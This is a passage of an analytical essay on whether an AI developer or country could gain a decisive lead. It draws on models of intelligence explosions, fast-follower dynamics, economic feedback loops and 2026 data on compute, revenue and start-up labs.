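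The rival would also need enough computing power to train GPT-9, and GPT-8 would have to help when asked. Whitfill doubts that OpenAI could stop its model from helping competitors, either legally or technically. A ban would be hard to enforce if the rival could split the work into ordinary programming and mathematics tasks.

The people who replied to him mostly accept this but question whether the rival would get access at all. A developer could keep its best general system for internal use and sell a significantly weaker one. It could also sell very capable systems that do only one narrow job, or sell what the AI produces, such as a new medicine, instead of the AI itself. A rival could buy and study the medicine, but it still couldn't use the developer's AI to work on GPT-9.

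Limiting how much each customer can use a model could also work. If automating research required running huge numbers of AI researchers for weeks, a developer could let customers use GPT-8 for everyday work but not on the scale of a research laboratory. Developers already make smaller trade-offs of this kind. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors can't train on it, and it claims that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its models on OpenAI's outputs.

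These replies make the fast-follower argument depend on whether developers earn more by releasing their best systems or by keeping them internal. A developer that keeps its best system internal gives up some of the revenue that pays for chips, and while several companies are level, it loses customers to those that release theirs. Holding back becomes more attractive if the system can earn more by speeding up research than by serving customers. A rival could get around all the restrictions by stealing the model itself, and could then run as many copies as its chips allowed.

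### How earlier technological leads eroded

A broader reason to expect leads in AI to disappear is that earlier technological leads did. Britain once had a near-monopoly on industrial machinery, and the United States once dominated semiconductors. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on whether AI could break this pattern, attributes the loss of both leads to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. Britain lost its lead despite active efforts to keep it. In January 2025, DeepSeek appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost and under American export controls, and many people concluded that AI would follow the same course.

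The two cases are good evidence that leads erode, but both leads lasted for decades. Rivals had time to send people abroad, buy or copy equipment, train workers and build factories. AI rivals might have much less time. The essay describes simulations of a leader and a follower, in which a decisive economic advantage means a hundredfold income gap that is still growing. In the runs where self-accelerating AI progress produced such an advantage, it took a median of about ten years, and as little as three. The simulations are not calibrated forecasts, but a lead that took 30 years to erode would last longer than the median time to a decisive advantage.

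A defender of the historical argument can reply that imitation will speed up as well. If AI made both discovery and copying ten times faster, a lead of 30 years would shrink to three, and a lead of four months to less than two weeks. An equal speedup is plausible for software, which an AI researcher could examine and rebuild quickly. It is less plausible where copying depends on slow steps such as building factories or getting a spy into a company. If discovery sped up tenfold and copying only twofold, followers would fall further behind in capability even though they were copying faster than anyone had before.

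Britain was industrially superior for decades, and the later spread of its machinery was little comfort to the countries it colonised. But it never dominated the world completely, so a long lead may matter a great deal without being decisive in Bostrom's sense.

### What the view must assume

Rivals could stay close even if progress is fast, developers guard their work, and several causes of today's closeness disappear. They may need only one good way to get the leader's advances. If states could steal the newest models every few weeks, it would hardly matter that researchers had stopped publishing.

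This view must assume that at least one such route stays open after the leader has a strong reason to close them all, and that several rivals have the chips and skill to use what they get through it. It must also assume that nearly equal systems give their owners nearly equal power. If Yudkowsky is right that some abilities matter only once they are complete, a rival a few weeks behind could be helpless during those weeks.

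The most demanding assumption behind this view is that rivals can copy an advance before the leader uses it to gain power over them. As research accelerates, they will have to copy faster just to keep the capability gap from growing. Even if copying an advance costs far less than developing it, rivals may still get it too late.

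## The view that AI doing AI research will let one developer pull ahead

The leading companies employ similarly talented researchers, so the company with the best model is not necessarily much faster than its rivals at making the next one. But if models did the research, the developer with the best model would also have the best researchers, and could use them to get further ahead. People who hold this view expect a small lead to become a large one before rivals can copy whatever produced it.

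### From I. J. Good to AI 2027

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's paper and treats intelligence as something a mind can reinvest. An AI that improves itself is then better able to make the next improvement, and Yudkowsky asks how large the return is. He had argued in 2008 that computers improved exponentially while their designers stayed as clever as before. He thought it would be odd if progress followed the same curve once the improving computers did the research.

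Bostrom applied the idea to rival projects in 2014. He described an AI's rate of improvement as the design effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, he expected the effort to rise faster after a "crossover", the point at which much of it comes from the AI itself.

The crossover could let a project with a moderate lead reach superintelligence before its rival reaches the crossover. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and only three more to reach superintelligence. A rival reaches human-level AI six months after the leader. When the leader reaches superintelligence at twelve months, the rival is still three months short of the crossover.

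Leads of six months have been common in earlier technology races. Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted for military or symbolic reasons, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher. The second country trailed the first by between one month and five years. If superintelligence took only days or weeks to develop from human-level AI, that would be shorter than even the smallest of those lags.

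Some of Bostrom's readers questioned whether such a fast takeoff would happen inside a single project. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, pointed out that before the crossover most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he expected machines to become better than people at nearly all mental tasks but found it hard to accept a "local explosion" of one machine built by one project. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff circular because each of his arguments is plausible only if some important part of the process is already fast.

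In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, agreed with Bostrom that very rapid changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage. He thought this especially likely if the changes surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Aschenbrenner applied the argument to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AGI by about 2027 and, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, vastly superhuman systems roughly a year later. If the intelligence explosion is that rapid, he argues, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, so a lead of months could be decisive. For other cases, he usually writes of a lead of one to three years.

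The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, turned the argument into a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A country that has the bomb, and knows that its rival will have one next year, must use its advantage now or lose it. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union but did not use that advantage against it. A developer with a superintelligence might have less time to decide, but it might also have less violent options than bombing, such as bloodless regime change.

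### The arithmetic of a fixed lag

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability exactly three months after the leader, and capability doubles at regular intervals. The leader's capability is then 2^n times the follower's, where n is the number of doublings in three months (the lag divided by the doubling time).

| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
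|---|---|---|
| Four months | 0.75 | About 1.7 |
| One month | 3 | 8 |
| One week | 13 | About 8,000 |

The follower is three months behind in every row.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count AI software as having doubled when it has improved enough to help research as much as running twice as many copies of the old AI would. By this measure, a leader with an eightfold advantage has the equivalent of eight times as many automated researchers on the same chips. This doesn't imply that the leader's AI is eight times as intelligent, or that the leader could win a war against the follower.

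The doubling times in the table are guesses, but they have some basis. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, or faster if improvements in what AI can do are included. They use one month as an illustrative doubling time for when AI first does all the research, and think it could later fall to a few days or less.

The first automated researchers might start more slowly than that. If an AI had to work for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to remove this inefficiency within months or a few years, but until then a follower could catch up at roughly today's pace.

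If the follower stays three months behind, the leader has each new ability to itself for three months. Suppose one of these abilities is finding the weaknesses in every military network in the world. The follower's system will be able to do the same three months later, but by then the leader's will have another new ability. This can continue for as long as the leader keeps improving.

The gap closes if the leader reaches a plateau, perhaps because its software is as good as its chips allow. The leader's advantage then lasts exactly as long as the follower's lag. In the example with weekly doublings, the leader is about 8,000 times as capable as the follower on the day it stops improving. Nine weeks later it is 16 times as capable, and after 13 weeks the two are level.

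To keep its advantage, the leader has to use the window to do something with lasting effects. Bostrom imagines it disabling competing projects. Rivals could see this coming, and *Situational Awareness* warns that they would have a strong incentive to knock out the leader's computing clusters before it could turn its software lead into a physical advantage, such as impenetrable missile defences.

### How the lag could change

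Real developers would not follow identical paths. Copying shortens the lag, and Aschenbrenner thinks the most valuable secrets would be easy to pass on. Training a very large model takes practical skill, but he believes Chinese developers already have it and that someone could explain the newest algorithms to them in an hour-long call. He estimates that within a few years, America's better algorithms could give it as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and he expects China to steal them unless American companies become much more secure.

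If China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion with almost no lag behind the leader. It might then overtake the leader if it took fewer precautions.

Precautions can shorten a lead even if nothing is stolen. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might want to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. If its rival kept going, a leader that began two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead, but one that began two months ahead would be four months behind.

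The lag would be longer if the leader also had more computing power. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every week and needs 12 doublings to reach superintelligence. A follower with half as many chips can run half as many automated researchers, so each doubling takes it two weeks. If it starts 13 weeks after the leader, it will finish 25 weeks after the leader. This somewhat overstates the effect of chips, because researchers working in parallel often get in one another's way, so doubling their number does not quite double the speed of their work.

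Withholding tools can have a similar effect. A follower that uses the leader's models to write its code will slow down when it loses access to them, and may then take longer on each stage than the leader did.

Bostrom adds that a follower may find copying harder the further it falls behind, like a racing cyclist who drops too far back to be sheltered from the wind by the riders in front. Once the leader's systems rely on methods the follower has never used, the follower may be unable to use a stolen improvement. Imitation may therefore not always help followers catch up. This argument applies more to stolen ideas than to a stolen model, which a thief could run without understanding how it worked.

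### Returns to research

Whether doubling times will fall to a week depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Eth and Davidson explain this with a simple model that starts with one AI and in which every AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once the first AI has written two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing, because each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, while the workforce only doubles.

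Now suppose that each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The first doubling still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half and the third a little over one. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months, which is impossible, so the model must break down before then.

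The parameter *r* determines which of these cases applies. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If *S* is the level of the software and *R* is total research, *S* is proportional to *Rʳ*. Once AIs do the research, *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*, so the percentage growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S* to the power of (1 − 1/*r*). When *r* is above 1, this exponent is positive and the percentage growth rate rises as the software improves. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls.

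The effect on competition can be large. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take 81 days in total. A leader would therefore reach physical limits before a rival three months behind had automated its own research. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. The leader would be about five times as capable as the same rival when the rival automated its research, but only about 1.7 times as capable one year after the leader's own automation.

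Unlike Bostrom's general argument, a claim about *r* can be tested with data before anyone has automated research. Researchers at Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency for image recognition with growth in the number of people in the field. Their central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain class of logic problem. Eth and Davidson adjust for improvements that these figures miss, such as better ways of using a model after training, and estimate *r* at about 1 to 4.

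They then lower the estimate to about 0.5 to 2, because developers' computing power kept growing throughout the period the data cover. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a developer suddenly had a million automated researchers and no more chips than before, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments. Easy discoveries might also run out sooner, because each new generation of larger computers made it possible to try new methods, and that would stop with a fixed stock of chips.

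Automated researchers could get around some of this. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment takes less computing power. Researchers can also learn about large models from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson also expect AIs to design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

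Another possible bottleneck is training, which can take months for a new model. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. An explosion would then be slower but still possible.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) puts more weight on this delay. It examines the "generation time", the time between an AI and the better AI it helps to build. Growth can approach infinity at a particular date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, so such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Progress could still be faster than exponential if the generation time doesn't shrink this way. The generation time also limits how far ahead a leader can get. If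 a generation can't be shorter than a month, a rival three months behind is at most about three generations behind, though each generation might be a big improvement.

Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming a fixed stock of chips and no human decision to slow down. Their range for *r* includes values above and below 1, so the evidence they had in 2025 doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. If a shortage of chips for experiments were the main constraint, the developer with the most chips would be more likely to lead than the one with the most capable AI.

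### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could pull ahead without an intelligence explosion. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's description that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He first argued from military history that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world at several points in the last 300 years. He reasoned that a lead of three years should therefore be enough if progress is 10 times faster, and about four months if it is 100 times faster. Technology companies sometimes have leads of that length.

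Kokotajlo argued that a developer could pull ahead even if it couldn't innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, provided that it kept its discoveries secret and went on using everyone else's. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a month. One developer makes ten of them and keeps them secret, while the others publish the remaining 90. After a year, the secretive developer can use all 1,200 discoveries, and its rivals can use 1,080.

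A developer can pull ahead by hoarding its discoveries only if they don't leak. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought an AI company would find secrecy easier, because spies would have only a few years to steal from one company, whereas they had decades to steal from the whole British economy. He expected leaks to become only slightly more frequent as research sped up, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

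The leader would also need money while it sold little of what it discovered. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind, now part of Google, had never made a profit, but its parent company kept funding it. He saw no reason investors or governments would become much less patient.

The other developers might respond by pooling their discoveries and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because he believed AI research depended heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. A successful coalition would also count as a project itself, and might gain a decisive advantage. His reply is weaker if progress depends mainly on chips, which companies can pool without bringing their best researchers together.

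In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo first restated the argument in a stronger form. He supposed that one project already had a sufficient lead when progress began to speed up, and asked only whether that lead would last for a few years. Spies and lost sales would tend to shorten it. But the leader could attract the best staff and the most investment, collect more data from its larger user base, and lobby for regulations that kept competitors out. He had thought the lead would, if anything, grow.

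This comparison left out how faster progress affects the existing lead. In the example above, the hoarder is 120 discoveries ahead after a year. Its rivals gain 90 discoveries a month, so they are 40 days behind. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rivals gain 900 discoveries a month, and their 120-discovery deficit amounts to only four days. The hoarder also makes discoveries ten times as fast, but it would need almost 11 months at the new pace to restore its 40-day lead.

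Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because it rested on a confusion between a lead in ideas and a lead in clock time. A project that made only a small share of the world's discoveries would find it very hard to stay three years ahead while everyone sped up tenfold. He compares this to turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

He told a commenter that correcting the mistake led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely research is spread among developers, the more strongly faster progress works against any one of them.

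He still thought a single company could gain a decisive advantage, and that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. In the example, a developer that made and hoarded 30 of the 100 monthly discoveries would be about five months ahead after a year, compared with 40 days for one that made ten. He bases the 30 per cent figure on judgement rather than a model.

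Another commenter asked whether the power to dominate others might depend on the number of secret discoveries rather than the lead in years. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said that his model was a bit janky. If the commenter was right, the correction weakens the original argument less. When research speeds up, the hoarder's lead over its rivals falls to four days, but it still has 120 discoveries that they lack, and that number keeps rising.

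### Speed and secrecy

For one developer to pull ahead in this way, AI has to take over most AI research and speed it up greatly before progress levels off. The leader must also get much of its progress from its own AI systems and keep that progress from its rivals. It must then use its advantage before losing it.

Faster progress won't widen the leader's advantage unless the leader can also keep its progress to itself. The size of the advantage depends on the follower's lag divided by the time it takes capability to double, so it stays the same if both shrink by the same factor. If capability doubles every four months and the follower is four months behind, the leader is twice as capable. It would still be twice as capable if research and copying both became ten times faster.

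The argument therefore depends more on the premise that rivals' lag will shrink more slowly than the doubling time than on whether *r* is above 1. If *r* is 0.7, progress slows down, but a rival three months behind still faces a fivefold gap at first. A rival that obtained the leader's newest model within a week would be at most twofold behind, even if capability doubled every week.

Kokotajlo expected that leaks would hardly speed up, which supports this premise, and his retraction doesn't change that. When a commenter raised the point, he agreed that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely with AI than in earlier periods of acceleration, but he was unsure whether slower leaks would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

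But one theft could undo months of secrecy. Although a rival stealing individual discoveries would have to steal more of them as research accelerated, stealing the latest model would give it the benefit of most of the discoveries that went into that model. The leader would have to prevent every such theft until it had used its advantage, including thefts by governments that believed they had only a few weeks left to act.

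## The view that money, chips and industry will decide it

A rival that steals the leader's newest model still needs chips to run it, and factories and customers to turn its work into income. Nobody can copy those quickly. People who think wealth will decide the contest describe a loop in which AI raises a country's income, the income buys chips and factories, and these let the country use more AI and earn still more. They think this loop could widen a lead even if the best models stayed close in capability.

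### RAND's model of two economies

Tobias Sytsma turned this idea into a mathematical model in RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published in February 2026. The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc of countries. Sytsma tracks the gap between them in AI capability, deployment (how much of the economy's work AI does) and the hardware that runs the AI. AI in the model can do any job a person can, so an economy can add workers by running more copies.

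He measures each gap as a logarithm. A gap of zero means the two are level, and a gap of 1 means the leader has about 2.7 times as much as the follower. If *x* is the capability gap, *z* the deployment gap, *h* the hardware gap and *y* the income gap, the yearly rates of change are:

- for *x*: λₓ*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- for *z*: ρ*x* + λ_z*z* − τ(*z* − *h*), where the last term applies only when *z* is larger than *h*
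- for *h*: μ*y* + λₕ*h*

The income gap is 0.7 times (*x* + *z*) plus 0.3 times the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. The leader also gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. During that time, all three gaps get an extra push, which then fades.

Nobody knows the true values of the coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range |
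|---|---|---|
| λₓ | Whether the capability gap grows by itself (positive) or closes through copying (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much AI improves through being used | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| λ_z | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λₕ | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
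| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If λₓ is −0.14, copying alone would halve the capability gap in about five years. The values of μ correspond to spending that ranges from roughly today's level for cloud infrastructure, a few tenths of a per cent of world output, to a wartime effort of 10 per cent.

A lead can grow in three ways in this model. The simplest is research feedback, in which better AI speeds up the development of better AI, so that λₓ is positive.

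The second is learning from deployment. Suppose the capability and deployment gaps are equal, and each would shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap also gains 30 per cent a year from the other, so both grow by 10 per cent. If β and ρ are only 0.1, both gaps shrink by 10 per cent. In general, the gaps grow when βρ is larger than λₓλ_z, as in the first example, where βρ is 0.09 and λₓλ_z is 0.04. The leader can then pull away even though the follower keeps copying its technology.

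The third is reinvestment in hardware. When chips or electricity are scarce, the richer bloc can buy more of them. It then runs more AI, learns more from using it, and earns more to spend on the next round. A shortage of chips therefore protects the leader's position.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of coefficients for 20 simulated years each. Between about 40 and 60 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold income gap that was still growing, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded to productivity. Starting from equal incomes, growth rates would have to differ by about 26 percentage points every year to produce a hundredfold gap in 20 years.

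About a fifth of runs returned to balance. In the rest the gap was growing but had not reached a hundredfold, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how many runs diverged, but it made the ones that did diverge more extreme.

Research feedback was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached it by accumulation alone, 80 through hardware and two through learning from deployment. Runs driven by learning from deployment usually hit a hardware shortage as deployment grew, and reinvestment then took over. Sytsma's essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written alongside the report, gives a median time of 14.5 years for the accumulation runs and about ten years for those with research feedback.

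The 40 to 60 per cent figure depends heavily on the range chosen for λₓ. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs included research feedback from the start. About 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500. For someone who doubts that AI research will have this feedback, the 5 per cent is the relevant result.

The top of the range is uncertain. Sytsma derived it from Eth and Davidson's estimates by assuming that only the leader automates its research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, that half of the progress matters to the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speedup after followers copy its work. If followers copied nearly everything, λₓ would be close to zero or negative.

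On the other hand, the figure of 82 may understate the importance of accumulation, because Sytsma counted every run with a positive λₓ as a case of research feedback, even if the other two loops contributed a lot.

He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective policy combined limits on the leader's hardware with measures to slow its research. Its strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the accumulation runs but only 12 per cent of the runs with research feedback. A medium version prevented the gap in 68 and 6 per cent, respectively. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, even in the strongest version, prevented it in only 19 per cent of the accumulation runs and under 1 per cent of the runs with research feedback.

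The results of the two kinds of run differ partly because of how strong Sytsma made the policies. The strongest policy lowers λₓ by only 0.06, so a run that started at 0.3 keeps most of its research feedback. A policy that did more to stop the leader's research, such as sabotage, might work better. Acting earlier helped. Against research feedback, the strongest policy succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small.

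The model also assumes that copying does not get easier as the gap widens. Sytsma acknowledges that if it did, some leads that grow without limit in his simulations would settle at a large but fixed size.

His essay suggests that economic gaps could keep widening even if AI capabilities converged, but the equations support a narrower claim. If the capability gap is zero and stays there, the hardware gap can't grow, because reinvestment adds at most 10 per cent a year to it and at least 10 per cent erodes by itself. The leader's advantage accumulates in the model because using more AI improves its technology, which includes know-how in using AI as well as the quality of its best AI model. The gap between two blocs with equally good AI models could therefore still widen, but if they were also equal in know-how, the smaller one would catch up.

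### Growth that depends on size

Tom Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* does apply to countries with the same technology. Today, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output. He thinks growth would speed up as an economy got larger, although he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

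Suppose two economies have sizes 2 and 1, and each has a yearly growth rate of 5 per cent times its size. At first they grow at 10 and 5 per cent. An economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches size Y₀ / (1 − 0.05Y₀*t*) after *t* years. After nine years the larger economy has reached 20 and the smaller about 1.8, so the larger has gone from twice the size of the smaller to eleven times. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after ten years, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to outgrow the rest, and he finds it plausible that advanced technology could let output double in weeks.

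Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. If three economies of size 1 traded with one another and excluded the economy of size 2, their combined size would reach 30 after six years, while the excluded economy would reach 5. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

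Even a country with more than half of world output would need foreign suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to replace them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The largest economy would still be the largest, and if output later doubled every few months or weeks, it would soon recover. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

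Davidson takes the copying of technology more seriously. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. Davidson thinks the bans on foreign sales needed to prevent such copying would take a large, well-coordinated effort and would go against many Americans' belief in free trade and in their democratic allies. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try to outgrow other countries.

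Kokotajlo replied that automation would greatly reduce leaks. No human spy could join a project run entirely by AIs, and he thought it would be easier to stop AIs from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he thought spies and hackers accounted for only a small part of copying and that rivals learned more from products and publications. Automation would not stop a rival from buying a robot and taking it apart.

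Another objection is that any group that outgrew the rest would set a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Davidson finds the objection less convincing when a shared ideology holds the group together, or when the group is a single country whose government can stop part of it from breaking away.

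His second argument is that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an economy far larger than any possible on Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources, but even a proportional share could preserve its lead. A country that reached 90 per cent of world output through better technology, and then took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, would stay far ahead even after others caught up with its technology.

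Davidson calls the whole essay speculative. If growth comes to depend on the size of an economy, a country's share of the world economy when AI takes over most work could matter more than whether its best model is a few months ahead.

### Computing power and revenue in 2026

A similar loop could operate between companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and customers' payments buy the next generation of computing power. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) analyses a loop based on data. In its model, the industry tips towards a natural monopoly once a company's AI improves fast enough from the data it collects, relative to how quickly old data loses its value.

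Ownership of chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter.

The companies that own computing power are often not the ones that develop the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, while Google rents out much of its own or needs it for other products. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

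So far, owning more chips has not put a company ahead. Meta owns a huge number of them but still trailed the three leading developers in 2026, two of which own hardly any. Those two rent their chips, which they could no longer do if the owners decided to keep the chips for themselves.

Revenue is concentrated in two of the independent developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts third-quarter 2026 revenue at about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, although the two have calculated revenue differently in the past. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent from the second quarter and OpenAI's by nearly 50 per cent, so Anthropic earned about 1.7 times as much as OpenAI in both quarters.

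If higher income reliably widened a company's lead, Anthropic should not have overtaken OpenAI, which had been the larger company until earlier in the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat between the end of September and the end of November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below plan. These figures cannot safely be compared with earlier ones because OpenAI had revised its recurring revenue down from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly for accounting reasons, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026).

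The loop also works only if income pays for the chips, which is not yet true of OpenAI. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so its revenue covered less than half of its costs. Anthropic lost $567 million and was close to breaking even.

OpenAI therefore depends on investors, who valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, while Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its public listing. If investors abandoned OpenAI, a rival's small lead could become a large one much faster than it would through revenue alone.

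Whether AI as a whole is becoming more concentrated depends on what one counts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, uses an index that would be 10,000 if one producer made everything and 500 if 20 producers had equal shares. The index for models released by each developer was only about 490 in 2025. The index for models released by each country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, slightly above the 5,000 it would be if two countries each had half. The 2026 figure is shaky because it covers only 23 models up to July. The index also weights minor and major models equally.

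In 2025 Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of the models in that sample and American ones 41 per cent. Other countries were falling behind, but neither China nor the United States was outgrowing the other, at least in the number of models.

### Whether new companies can reach the frontier

If money and chips decide the outcome, new companies should find it increasingly hard to catch up. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six well-funded start-ups will have a frontier model. It counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, for an unreleased model, if independent experts judge it to be that good.

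| Start-up | Capital raised | Forecast computing power, end of 2028 | Forecast date of first frontier model, with 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | 0.29 gigawatts | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | 0.12 gigawatts | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | Over $2 billion | 0.9 gigawatts | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
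| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 gigawatts | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
| Discovery Loop | First round still open | 0.21 gigawatts | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | 0.028 gigawatts | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

OpenAI's Stargate project is heading for about ten gigawatts, more than ten times the highest forecast in the table. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six has a model that seriously competes with theirs. The forecast ranges are too wide to rank the six reliably, but even the most optimistic dates are in late 2027 or later.

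The start-ups' first models fit this picture, as a few billion dollars apparently buys a place in the middle of the field. Thinking Machines' Inkling ranked thirteenth of about 100 models on the Artificial Analysis index when it appeared. Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scored 30 points when fifth place required 54.

Newcomers could have an easier time than these figures imply. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that rented computing power, lower running costs and open-weight models all make it cheaper to start. Chip makers may help too. In July, Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence and gave the company priority access to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

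Anthropic was also a newcomer in 2021, with less computing power than its main rivals. But frontier models have become far more expensive since then, and none of the six can yet pay for one from its own sales. Two of them, Ineffable and AMI, are betting on a different kind of AI. If they are right, today's distribution of chips and customers does little to predict who will build transformative AI.

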